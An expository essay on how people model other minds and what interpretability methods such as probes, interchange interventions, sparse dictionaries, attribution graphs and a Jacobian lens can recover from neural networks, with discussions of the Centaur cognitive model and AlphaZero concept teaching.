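According to the *simulation* account, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986, we use our own minds as models of other people's. We imagine arriving late, notice how we react and assume that the traveller reacts the same way, so we don't need a rule about near misses. Simulation requires very little knowledge of how minds work, but it gives the right answer only if the other mind resembles ours. A theory can describe any kind of system, but someone has to discover the theory first.

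Mistakes in predicting behavior provide some evidence about which method people use. In 1975 Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted $8.67 on average to give it up, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Most people don't expect such a large difference, although they would probably behave the same way. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols argued in 1992 that surprises like this count against simulation, because people who ran their own decision-making process would have predicted the result. Defenders of simulation replied that imagining a situation leaves out details that affect the people in it.

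Other mistakes are evidence for simulation. When people know something that others don't, they often assume the others know it too, as we'd expect if they forgot to set their own knowledge aside before imagining the other person's position. Many philosophers now think people use both methods. The two are hard to separate by experiment, because a detailed enough set of unstated rules could copy a simulation step by step, just as Anderson's descriptions could copy mental pictures.

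### The same belief in two minds

In *gemini modeling*, an essay he finished in 2022, Benson-Tilsen gives a more specific account of what similar minds have in common. (The term is unrelated to Google's Gemini models.) He imagines a woman called Alice who usually eats Cheerios for breakfast. One morning she comes downstairs but doesn't fetch a bowl or go to the cupboard. Then she sees green bananas on the counter and gets out a bowl, milk and the Cheerios.

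Most people can explain this at once. Alice thought the Cheerios had run out. She inferred from the unripe bananas that Bob had been shopping, so she concluded that there were Cheerios after all. To follow her reasoning, we use the thought "There are Cheerios in the cupboard" the same way she does. We can believe it, doubt it or act on it, and it means almost the same thing to us as to her. Benson-Tilsen calls this gemini modelling, which means understanding part of another mind by having the same thing in one's own.

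He distinguishes it from empathy, in which we adjust ourselves to be more like someone else. To predict Alice, we might imagine being hungrier or more forgetful than we are, but our tastes and skills would still differ from hers. We don't need to adjust ourselves this way to have the thought about the cupboard. We often do both together, because we find out what a belief leads to by imagining that we hold it. We can also do one without the other, as when someone does an impression of a silly friend just by acting sillier.

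A forester who wants to know where a tree will fall has some representation of its weight, but that representation doesn't press on any roots or hold up any branches. To find out whether termites have hollowed the trunk, the forester has to examine the tree. But we can learn more about Alice's belief that the cupboard contains Cheerios just by thinking about it. For instance, we can work out that she would stop believing it if she opened the cupboard and found it empty.

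Gemini modelling requires the same element in both minds and a context similar enough for it to work the same way. A belief, for example, needs a mind that draws conclusions and cares whether they are true. Benson-Tilsen compares the element to a gene. A machine that copies DNA can only duplicate a human gene, but a mouse embryo can switch the gene on and make its protein because mouse cells are enough like ours.

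One objection is that gemini modelling is just very accurate modelling, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that a much better model of the tree would blur the distinction. But he thinks beliefs are easier to model accurately, because truth and logic push different minds towards the same meaning, while nothing comparable makes different trees weigh about the same. He admits that his definition relies on words, such as "context", that he hasn't made precise, and he isn't sure whether the Wright brothers were gemini modelling a wing when they tested it in a wind tunnel.

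His account helps explain why we can infer so much from Alice's glance at some bananas. Two queries were enough for the one-unit network because the observer already knew its form. Similarly, we already share most of Alice's concepts and only have to work out which of a few likely beliefs she holds. We can still get it wrong. For example, she may have hesitated because she wasn't hungry yet.

### How unfamiliarity spreads

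Benson-Tilsen argues that this method will work less and less well on a mind that keeps learning things people don't know. The new elements are hard to understand because we have nothing like them. They also become part of the context for the mind's older elements, which can make the older ones harder to understand even if they haven't changed.

He compares this to computer code, which behaves differently if someone changes other code it relies on. Suppose a shop's program contains the instruction "add the prices", and someone replaces its adding routine with the odd binary operation that combines 36 and 59 into 31. The instruction reads the same, but a customer who trusts it will expect the wrong total. Similarly, an agent might keep its goal but adopt a new way of making decisions, and then pursue the goal in ways nobody expected. If a mind stopped rejecting contradictions, even its ordinary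 sentences would no longer mean what they would if we said them.

The effect compounds because each element that becomes less familiar is part of the context for others. An observer may not notice, because they lack the ideas to recognise the elements that cause the trouble. Benson-Tilsen adds that speed makes this worse. People's ideas change slowly, so a mind that changes quickly gives its ideas a kind of context that no human mind provides.

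The argument leaves open how quickly the trouble spreads, and some elements should be less affected by it. Benson-Tilsen accepts that we don't need to understand how a system searched for an answer if we can verify the answer. For example, if a system has to find two numbers that multiply to give a third, we can check its answer by multiplying. His point about truth and logic also counts against rapid spread, because a mind that learns a lot of new mathematics still has every reason to think that 36 + 59 is 95. We expect the trouble to be worst for elements such as goals and plans, whose effects depend on much of the rest of the mind.

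### Reading an alien computer's memory

Seeing inside a system may not help an observer who lacks the ideas it uses. The three tests of understanding came from a dialogue in which explorers find a working alien computer in some ruins and can watch its memory change. One speaker, Red, simplifies the problem by supposing that the computer is running a program that uses a hash table and that the observer has never come across hash tables.

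A hash table lets a program find an item without searching for it, because the item itself determines where the program stores it. Take a table of fruit prices with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9. The program counts *a* as 1, *b* as 2 and so on, adds up the letters of the fruit's name, and uses the last digit of the total as the slot number:

- *Fig* is 6 + 9 + 7 = 22, so it goes in slot 2.
- *Pear* is 16 + 5 + 1 + 18 = 40, so it goes in slot 0.
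- *Plum* is 16 + 12 + 21 + 13 = 62, so it should go in slot 2. The fig is already there, so the plum goes in the next free slot, slot 3.

To look up the price of pears, the program works out 40 again and goes straight to slot 0.

Someone reading the memory finds pear, a gap, fig and plum. If the program had stored the plum before the fig, their positions would be swapped. With seven slots and remainders after division by 7, the order would be fig, pear, plum, with gaps in different positions. Real programs may also mix in a random number that changes with each run. An expert on hash tables might recognise what was happening, but someone who didn't know about them could record correlations for months without realising that an item's name decides its place. Red expects the observer to struggle even if they can see all of the memory and the processor.

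Red advises the observer to use a computer for something that would be much easier with the missing idea, instead of continuing to stare at the memory. For example, the observer could try to run a slow calculation on a list of a million items, many of them repeated, without doing the same calculation twice. Comparing each item with all the earlier ones could take about 500 billion comparisons. Someone who struggles with this may invent a way to go straight to the place where an earlier result is stored, and will then know what to look for in the alien computer. An observer who can't identify such a task could follow vaguer advice, such as making a computer useful to a large business.

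Benson-Tilsen concludes that people can come to understand a system without seeing inside it. For example, someone who sees a calculator and later learns to add for other reasons can then understand much of what happens inside the calculator without opening it. He recommends that people try to understand minds by studying their own thinking, and by changing how they think and observing the results. He considers this more promising than trying to work out the structure of thought from recordings of neurons.

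### The case for starting from data

The other speaker, Blue, defends ordinary science, arguing that because brains are complicated, researchers should explain the simple things they can measure and work up from there. Red agrees that this would succeed eventually but thinks it would take far too long. Red also argues that researchers who demand that every new idea soon improve their predictions will throw out good ideas that need time to develop. For example, Red says, general relativity explains a small drift in Mercury's orbit, but studying the orbit would have been a poor way to discover the theory.

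History supports Red on Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's law allowed, and explained the drift with an idea astronomers already had, an undiscovered planet. Albert Einstein reached general relativity by working on a different problem, how to make gravity consistent with his earlier theory of relativity, and then used Mercury to check the result.

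But data has sometimes forced people to adopt a new idea they weren't looking for. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula that matched measurements of the light given off by hot objects. To derive it, he had to assume that energy comes in fixed amounts. He disliked this assumption, but it led to quantum theory. A smaller example from neural network research is the pizza procedure for adding on a clock face. Zhong and colleagues discovered it by examining trained networks, although they could describe it with geometry they already knew.

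Red's remedy also depends on giving the observer the right problem. A child and a language model both have to add, but the child works through one column at a time, while the model has a fixed number of layers that each do many things at once. Practising sums at school is therefore poor preparation for discovering the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Chip designers might make better guesses, because they also need fast answers from circuits that work in parallel, and they invented adders that look ahead for carries.

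Even an observer who invents the hash table can't be sure that the alien computer uses one, because a sorted list would also let it find items quickly. The observer could test this by storing an item whose slot is full and watching where it goes, which requires access to the computer. So the observer still needs data to choose between ideas, even if working on other problems is a better way to come up with them.

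Blue also points out that the observer might have a computer search for a program that does the useful task. The search could find one with a hash table inside, which would leave the observer, like the developers of neural networks, with a working program they don't understand.

### Where language models fall

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have had ample opportunity to pick up human concepts, and they can talk sensibly about people and everyday objects. But what they learn to say may not match what they do internally. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the 1, although it had computed the sum a different way. Someone who judges language models by their conversation may assume too readily that their concepts work the way ours do.

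*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model built to behave like people, and presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. The researchers collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote them out as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. The fine-tuning added only 0.15% as many weights as the original model had.

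Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested on experiments that weren't in Centaur's training data, including a familiar task with a new story about magic carpets, a gambling task with three options instead of the two in a closely related training task, and a set of logic questions. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean, calculated from their published scores) that each model assigned to what people did.

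| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychologists' model of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted the behavior of new participants better than the psychologists' models did in all but one experiment. It also helped predict how long people took, because they tended to be slower on choices where Centaur was less certain. After fine-tuning, its activations predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did.

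Centaur's close fit to human choices raises the question of whether it reaches its predictions the way people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the inference from similar behaviour to similar mechanisms the "ascription fallacy". Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to match people's choices, so a good match shows that the training worked, but not which of the many possible procedures it produced.

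### Testing Centaur beyond its predictions

To test what Centaur relies on, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took away information that a person would need. On the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the list of previous choices.

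Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and uses statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. The test with only previous choices is good evidence that such patterns matter. The result with the false instruction is harder to interpret, because Centaur learned to predict what participants did next. The participants hadn't received that instruction, so ignoring it led to better predictions. Centaur also did worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it uses some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

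Another test is to let the model make its own choices. A forecaster can predict people well by assuming they'll repeat their last choice, because people often do. But if it plays the game itself, it will repeat its first choice forever. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave Centaur a game with two options, one that paid out 80% of the time and one that paid out 20%. After 50 rounds they swapped the probabilities. People switch after several disappointing rounds. Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that now paid out less often. Llama without Centaur's training switched in a more human way, although it was worse at predicting the next choice. The researchers tested prediction in this game on choices generated by a simple learning model, not by people.

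Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur make its own choices, with better results. In a task that tests how much people explore, it averaged 54.1 points to people's 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues found a difference on the same task. People explore more with six choices left than with one, since they have more chances to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. Both results can be true, because a model can earn a human-like total with a different pattern of choices.

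Centaur also lacks some ordinary human limits. O'Grady (2025) reported critics' complaints that it could recall far too many digits and gave superhuman reaction times. One critic was Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol. He and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even a model with human limits might provide no theoretical insight, because predicting behaviour isn't the same as explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a path away from a unified theory of cognition.

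Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether a close fit is special to Centaur, using a task in which people make two choices in a row and learn from the rewards. Other language models, which had no special training on the task but could look up a description of its structure, predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The researchers also found strong matches to brain scans in models without such training. Unless all these other models work the way people do, neither kind of match is good evidence that Centaur does, though the results don't prove that it works differently.

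Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may make language models behave less like people. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which fine-tunes several other families of models on Centaur's data, cites recent evidence of this effect. An observer's own mind may therefore be a better guide to an early version of a model than to the version customers use.

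A model with an unknown mechanism can still help people find a theory. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro designed experiments and proposed theories of how people choose. Centaur simulated the participants, 25 in each experiment. The study then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and reports that theories built from simulated data can generalise to humans. The theories are explicit enough to run as programs, but they describe what people choose and don't explain how Centaur works.

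### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Centaur's mechanism is unfamiliar, but it was trained to imitate human behaviour. AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no human behaviour to imitate. It started with the rules of chess, learned by playing against itself, and became much stronger than any person. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

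When AlphaZero chooses a move, it searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred, *z*⁺, with those along a worse one, *z*⁻. They then looked for a list of numbers *v*, with most entries zero, for which

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, so *v* gives a higher score to the better line. They treated each such list as a possible concept and applied two tests to decide which ones to keep.

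The first test was whether another network could learn the concept from examples. The researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't seem to know the concept on positions with high scores, using the final version's choice of moves. If the concept was useful, the earlier version should find the right moves in new positions of the same kind. The second test was whether the concept was new to people. They kept concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's own games than from activations on human games.

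Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on several of the concepts, saw puzzles together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the last stage than in the first, with gains of roughly 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had only a dozen or so puzzles, so the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles.

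If the gains are real, the grandmasters learned a skill from positions and moves, without a stated rule, and could use it in positions they hadn't seen. This would partly meet one of the three tests of explicit understanding, applying an idea elsewhere. The study didn't test whether they could program the idea or teach it to another player in a few paragraphs. The list *v* doesn't state the idea either, because its entries refer to AlphaZero's activations.

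Gemini modelling suggests why examples might have been enough. The grandmasters had spent their lives with the same board, rules and kinds of plan as AlphaZero, so they already had a suitable context for its new ideas. A beginner given the same puzzles would probably have learned much less.

The grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which anyone can collect from outside, but the researchers had used AlphaZero's activations to select those examples. Someone with only a record of its games would have had plenty of similar moves, but no list of which ones belonged together.

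## What interpretability methods recover from inside

Someone with internal access to a network can record every activation, rerun the same input as often as they like, and change a single number to see what happens. Neuroscientists almost never have this much control over a brain.

Changing activations can answer questions that recording them can't. He and colleagues show this with a five-unit network in which the observer can record only three units. Each of the two hidden units has a fidelity, which is 1 if it always follows its rule and 0 if it follows it no more often than chance. The recordings depend only on the product of the two fidelities, so 0.8 and 0.4 are indistinguishable from 0.64 and 0.5, however long the observer watches. Setting one hidden unit by hand just once is enough to tell the two cases apart.

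In an AI model the difficulty is usually the reverse, because the observer can record billions of numbers but none of them is labeled. Researchers have developed several methods to find out what the numbers represent and how the network uses them.

### Probes

A probe tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information. In an adding network, for example, a researcher might want to know whether a layer records carries from the units column. They run the network on many sums, note which ones have a carry, and train a simple classifier to predict this from the activations. The classifier typically multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and predicts a carry if the total is above a threshold. The researcher ends up with the classifier's accuracy on new sums and a list of weights that describes how the activations differ when there is a carry.

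A high score can mislead because the probe may compute the carry itself. Suppose it takes the last digit of each number straight from the input, before the network has computed anything. For 36 + 59, it could add 6 and 9, check that 15 is above a threshold of 9.5, and output "carry". It would be right about every sum, even if the network then looked up the answer in a table.

A network may not use all the information it computes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models encode grammatical properties their task doesn't require, and that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much the model uses a property. A successful probe therefore suggests a variable that might appear in an account of the mechanism, but doesn't provide enough information to reconstruct the mechanism.

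### Interchange interventions

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can copy activations from one run into another, as He and colleagues did with their small recurrent networks. This is called an *interchange intervention*. The *donor* is the input to the run that supplies the activations, and the *base* is the input to the run that receives them.

Suppose a researcher thinks certain components of an adder hold the carry. The base input is 36 + 59, which has a carry, and the donor is 31 + 52, which doesn't. If the researcher is right, copying those components' activations from the donor run into the base run should make the network write a 5 in the units column and then add 3 and 5 without the extra 1, giving 85. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of sums. The share of runs in which the network's answer matches the proposed algorithm's is the *interchange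 intervention accuracy*.

Intervening on a network gives much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, but an intervention affects more than the components it targets. Hu and colleagues describe how later parts of a language model can partly compensate when researchers disable attention heads, so a small effect doesn't prove that a head was unused. A large effect can also mislead. Silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops the bird singing at once, yet after permanent damage to the same region it soon sings again. The sudden silencing had disrupted other parts of the brain that could function without the region. Copying activations into a network can also put it in a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works.

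An interchange intervention also requires a hypothesis. The researcher in the example had to think of carrying before testing for it. If swapping components changes the answer, the researcher learns that they affect it but not what they do.

### Sparse dictionaries

Researchers want to find a network's variables without guessing them in advance. Looking at neurons one at a time rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by encoding each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

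Two neurons can represent three concepts this way. "Cat" might be (1, 0), "bridge" (−0.5, 0.87) and "Tuesday" (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes for all three, so no single label fits it, but the three patterns are easy to tell apart as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

Researchers try to recover such patterns with a sparse dictionary. They collect activations from a large amount of text and train a second network to rebuild each set of activations by adding up a few patterns from a long list, the dictionary. Training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many patterns at once. For the two neurons above, a dictionary with three entries could describe each concept with one entry. Researchers call the entries *features* and usually label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

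The labels researchers give to features can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could correct the label because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A feature that seems to be about harmful requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can list all the cases.

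The features may also divide up the activations unhelpfully. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found only features that covered some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries split the contexts more finely. A narrow feature can also take cases away from a general one, so that the general feature covers something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". Hu and colleagues report that dictionaries trained separately on the same model can contain different features, even when the broader sets of patterns they cover are similar.

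### Attribution graphs

A list of features shows what might be present at each point in a computation, but not how one step leads to the next. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic's researchers used to trace 36 + 59, connect the features for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build them like this:

1. They train a kind of sparse dictionary called a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
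2. They run the original model on the prompt and record where its attention heads look. They then build a replacement in which the features stand in for the MLPs and the attention stays fixed. They add back whatever the features got wrong, so the replacement's output on this prompt matches the original's exactly.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight that connects them. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 contributes 3. If another feature contributes −1 and the added error contributes 0.5, the later feature receives 2.5.
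4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output, group similar features by hand, and test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph of this computation has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and these features lead to a feature for writing "DAG".

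The graph takes attention as fixed, so it explains very little when the important step is determining which earlier text the model attends to. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which depended on attention. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that seem to mark the correct answer. Graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even though a model may answer a question only because something has switched off a "can't answer" feature.

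The replacement could also reach the right output by different steps from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose circuit the researchers knew. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual penalty for using many features encouraged this. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

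For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses. When they disabled features in the original model, the effects on other features correlated with the graph's predictions at 0.72, where 1 would mean both ranked the effects in the same order. However, the replacement model predicted the effects of a change much better when they were measured a few layers later than when they were measured many layers later.

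### A mechanism recovered nearly in full

The clock procedure for modular addition is an example of a more complete result. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. They had trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round to 0 at 113. They used 30% of the possible pairs for training, and the network learned to answer the rest correctly.

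They found the procedure with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values into waves of different frequencies. When they applied it to the table of weights that represents the input numbers, a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the table. The network works with the angles *w<sub>k</sub>a* and *w<sub>k</sub>b*, where *a* and *b* are the inputs, *w<sub>k</sub>* = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52:

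1. The first weights convert each number into the sines and cosines of its angles.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of *w<sub>k</sub>*(*a* + *b*).
3. The last weights give each possible answer *c* a score close to a weighted sum of cos(*w<sub>k</sub>*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five frequencies.

The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. One frequency wouldn't be enough to identify it, because at *k* = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At the other four frequencies, the same wrong answer scores about −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right answer scores 5.

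Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the network's weights and activations. They also found that removing the five important frequencies damaged the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm. The account was least detailed about the second step. They showed that most of the MLP's neurons closely matched the required products of waves, but said less about how a neuron produces a product when it can only add its inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

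This result does well on the tests of explicit understanding. A programmer could rebuild the procedure in a few lines of code for 113 or any other number, and a student who knows some trigonometry could learn it from a page. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues extended the idea from rotations to other kinds of symmetry, though Dashiell Stander and colleagues later argued that networks combining permutations use a different method.

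The task made this much easier than usual because the researchers already knew the exact mathematics behind it and could check every possible input. Few language model capabilities offer either advantage.

### How much of a large model the graphs cover

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers said that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were among the successes, and even those graphs showed only part of the computation.

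Replacement models leave out much of the original model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with transcoder features, without correcting the errors. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on a test set that excluded tokens the original had found easy or got wrong. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a dictionary of 30 million features had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Neither figure accounts for the method's failure to explain attention or measures how much of the model anyone understands. The errors also matter more on some prompts. When the researchers gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, they couldn't trace why it refused, because nearly all of the graph at the scrambled words was unexplained error.

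A graph also covers only one of the many prompts that an account of a capability has to cover. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, so in principle they could provide a general account, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of them hard to interpret. Addition was an exception, where they could see, for example, that features for writing a number ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and similar features. Someone could use this to program an adder that combines a rough estimate with a table of last digits, so addition comes closer to passing the rebuilding test than most of the model's other abilities.

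Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts replications and extensions of this work by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes cross-layer transcoders among current methods but still lists incompleteness and scaling to larger models as open problems. It also covers the alternative of training networks to have few connections so that they are easier to read.

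### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to output, now or later in the text. The method doesn't require a trained dictionary.

The method starts by measuring how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer. The researchers average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

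*J<sub>ℓ</sub>* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>

Here *h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub> is the list of activations at layer *ℓ* and token position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. To read a new list of activations, the lens multiplies it by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* and then applies the model's usual final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the lens's reading. Averaging over many prompts identifies the tokens an activation generally disposes the model to output, not just its effect in one context.

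Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

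Swapping the "spider" pattern took effect earlier than swapping the pattern for the answer, "8", by about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" pattern simply contained some of the "8" pattern, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested what the model uses these patterns for. They gave it passages in one language, set different tasks, and swapped the pattern for that language's name with another's. This is what happened with a Spanish passage:

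| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" during all the tasks, but changing that representation affected only some of them. A probe would have detected the language every time without revealing this difference.

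These patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest at each position, Sonnet 4.5 still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but lost most of its ability to answer questions that depend on an unstated step. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the patterns to the small part of human brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

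The lens detects only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. In another test, the researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in various questions. The model gave the expected new answer in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong, and swaps of number words failed especially often.

The lens also shows the results of steps but not how the model carries them out. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. An engineer could use this to write a program that calculates in the same order, but would have to supply the methods of adding and multiplying.

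### Too many explanations

All these methods depend on some standard for deciding whether an explanation is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual standards pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first.

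Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues imitated this by testing every possible part of a network on its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, each with about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. Other researchers choose an algorithm first and then look for it in a network. Méloux and colleagues tried this with two algorithms and found both, in 159 different arrangements, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

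Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of competing circuit interpretations from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. Their test for circuits is also lenient, since it accepts a part that can compute XOR by itself, which may contribute little when the whole network is running. They suggest stricter standards that would also require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't resolve the disagreement in their experiments.

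Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that may activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the network. That may be enough for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. But an explicit understanding of a particular system has to match the procedure the system follows, and two incompatible accounts can't both match it. It's also unclear how far the result applies to language models, which are much larger and have to do many things with the same weights.

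### Applying neuroscience to a microprocessor

Complete recordings don't guarantee even one good explanation. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that engineers understand completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated processor running three video games. Removing certain transistors, one at a time, stopped one game from starting but not the others. These transistors performed simple operations, such as part of an addition, that the other games could do without, so it would be misleading to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. The activity of some transistors also correlated with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen,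 although they had no direct role in producing it. Other analyses detected real signals, including the processor's clock. None of the analyses showed how the processor is organised, with registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic and a decoder that interprets instructions.

Interpretability researchers have better tools than those Jonas and Kording tried. For example, copying a register's contents from one run to another would show that it stores a number the program later uses. But someone would first have to suspect that certain transistors formed a register, which is hard without the idea of a register, just as the alien computer's memory made little sense to someone who had never heard of hash tables.

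### Certified claims about circuits

He et al. are more optimistic about what interventions can establish. They audited 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220.

A typical claim is that at most two attention heads are enough to recall capital cities. To test it, the researchers give the model a question about one country and a donor question about another. They copy the chosen heads' outputs at the last token from the donor run into the first run, then check whether the model now gives the donor country's capital a higher probability than the first country's. At a threshold of 90%, the claim is true if some set of at most two heads produces this switch for more than 90% of randomly drawn question pairs. To certify the claim, the researchers must collect enough evidence to keep the chance of asserting a false claim to 5% or less.

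Before starting the audit, the researchers stated each claim and predicted how many interventions it would take. The certified claims took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and the number fell within the predicted range 89% of the time. This improves on measuring a circuit's success on a batch of prompts. In their tests, that practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

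They could also certify that no smaller set of heads was enough, by ruling out every single head or every pair. In one model family, recalling capitals took exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5-billion and 3-billion models.

These certificates are consistent with the results on XOR. A claim that some set of two heads is enough remains true if other sets would also be enough, and it doesn't establish what any of the heads computes. Earlier parts of the model may already have connected France with Paris by the last token, so that the heads only pass on the result. Swapping what the heads pass on could then change the model's answer without showing which part of the model made the connection.

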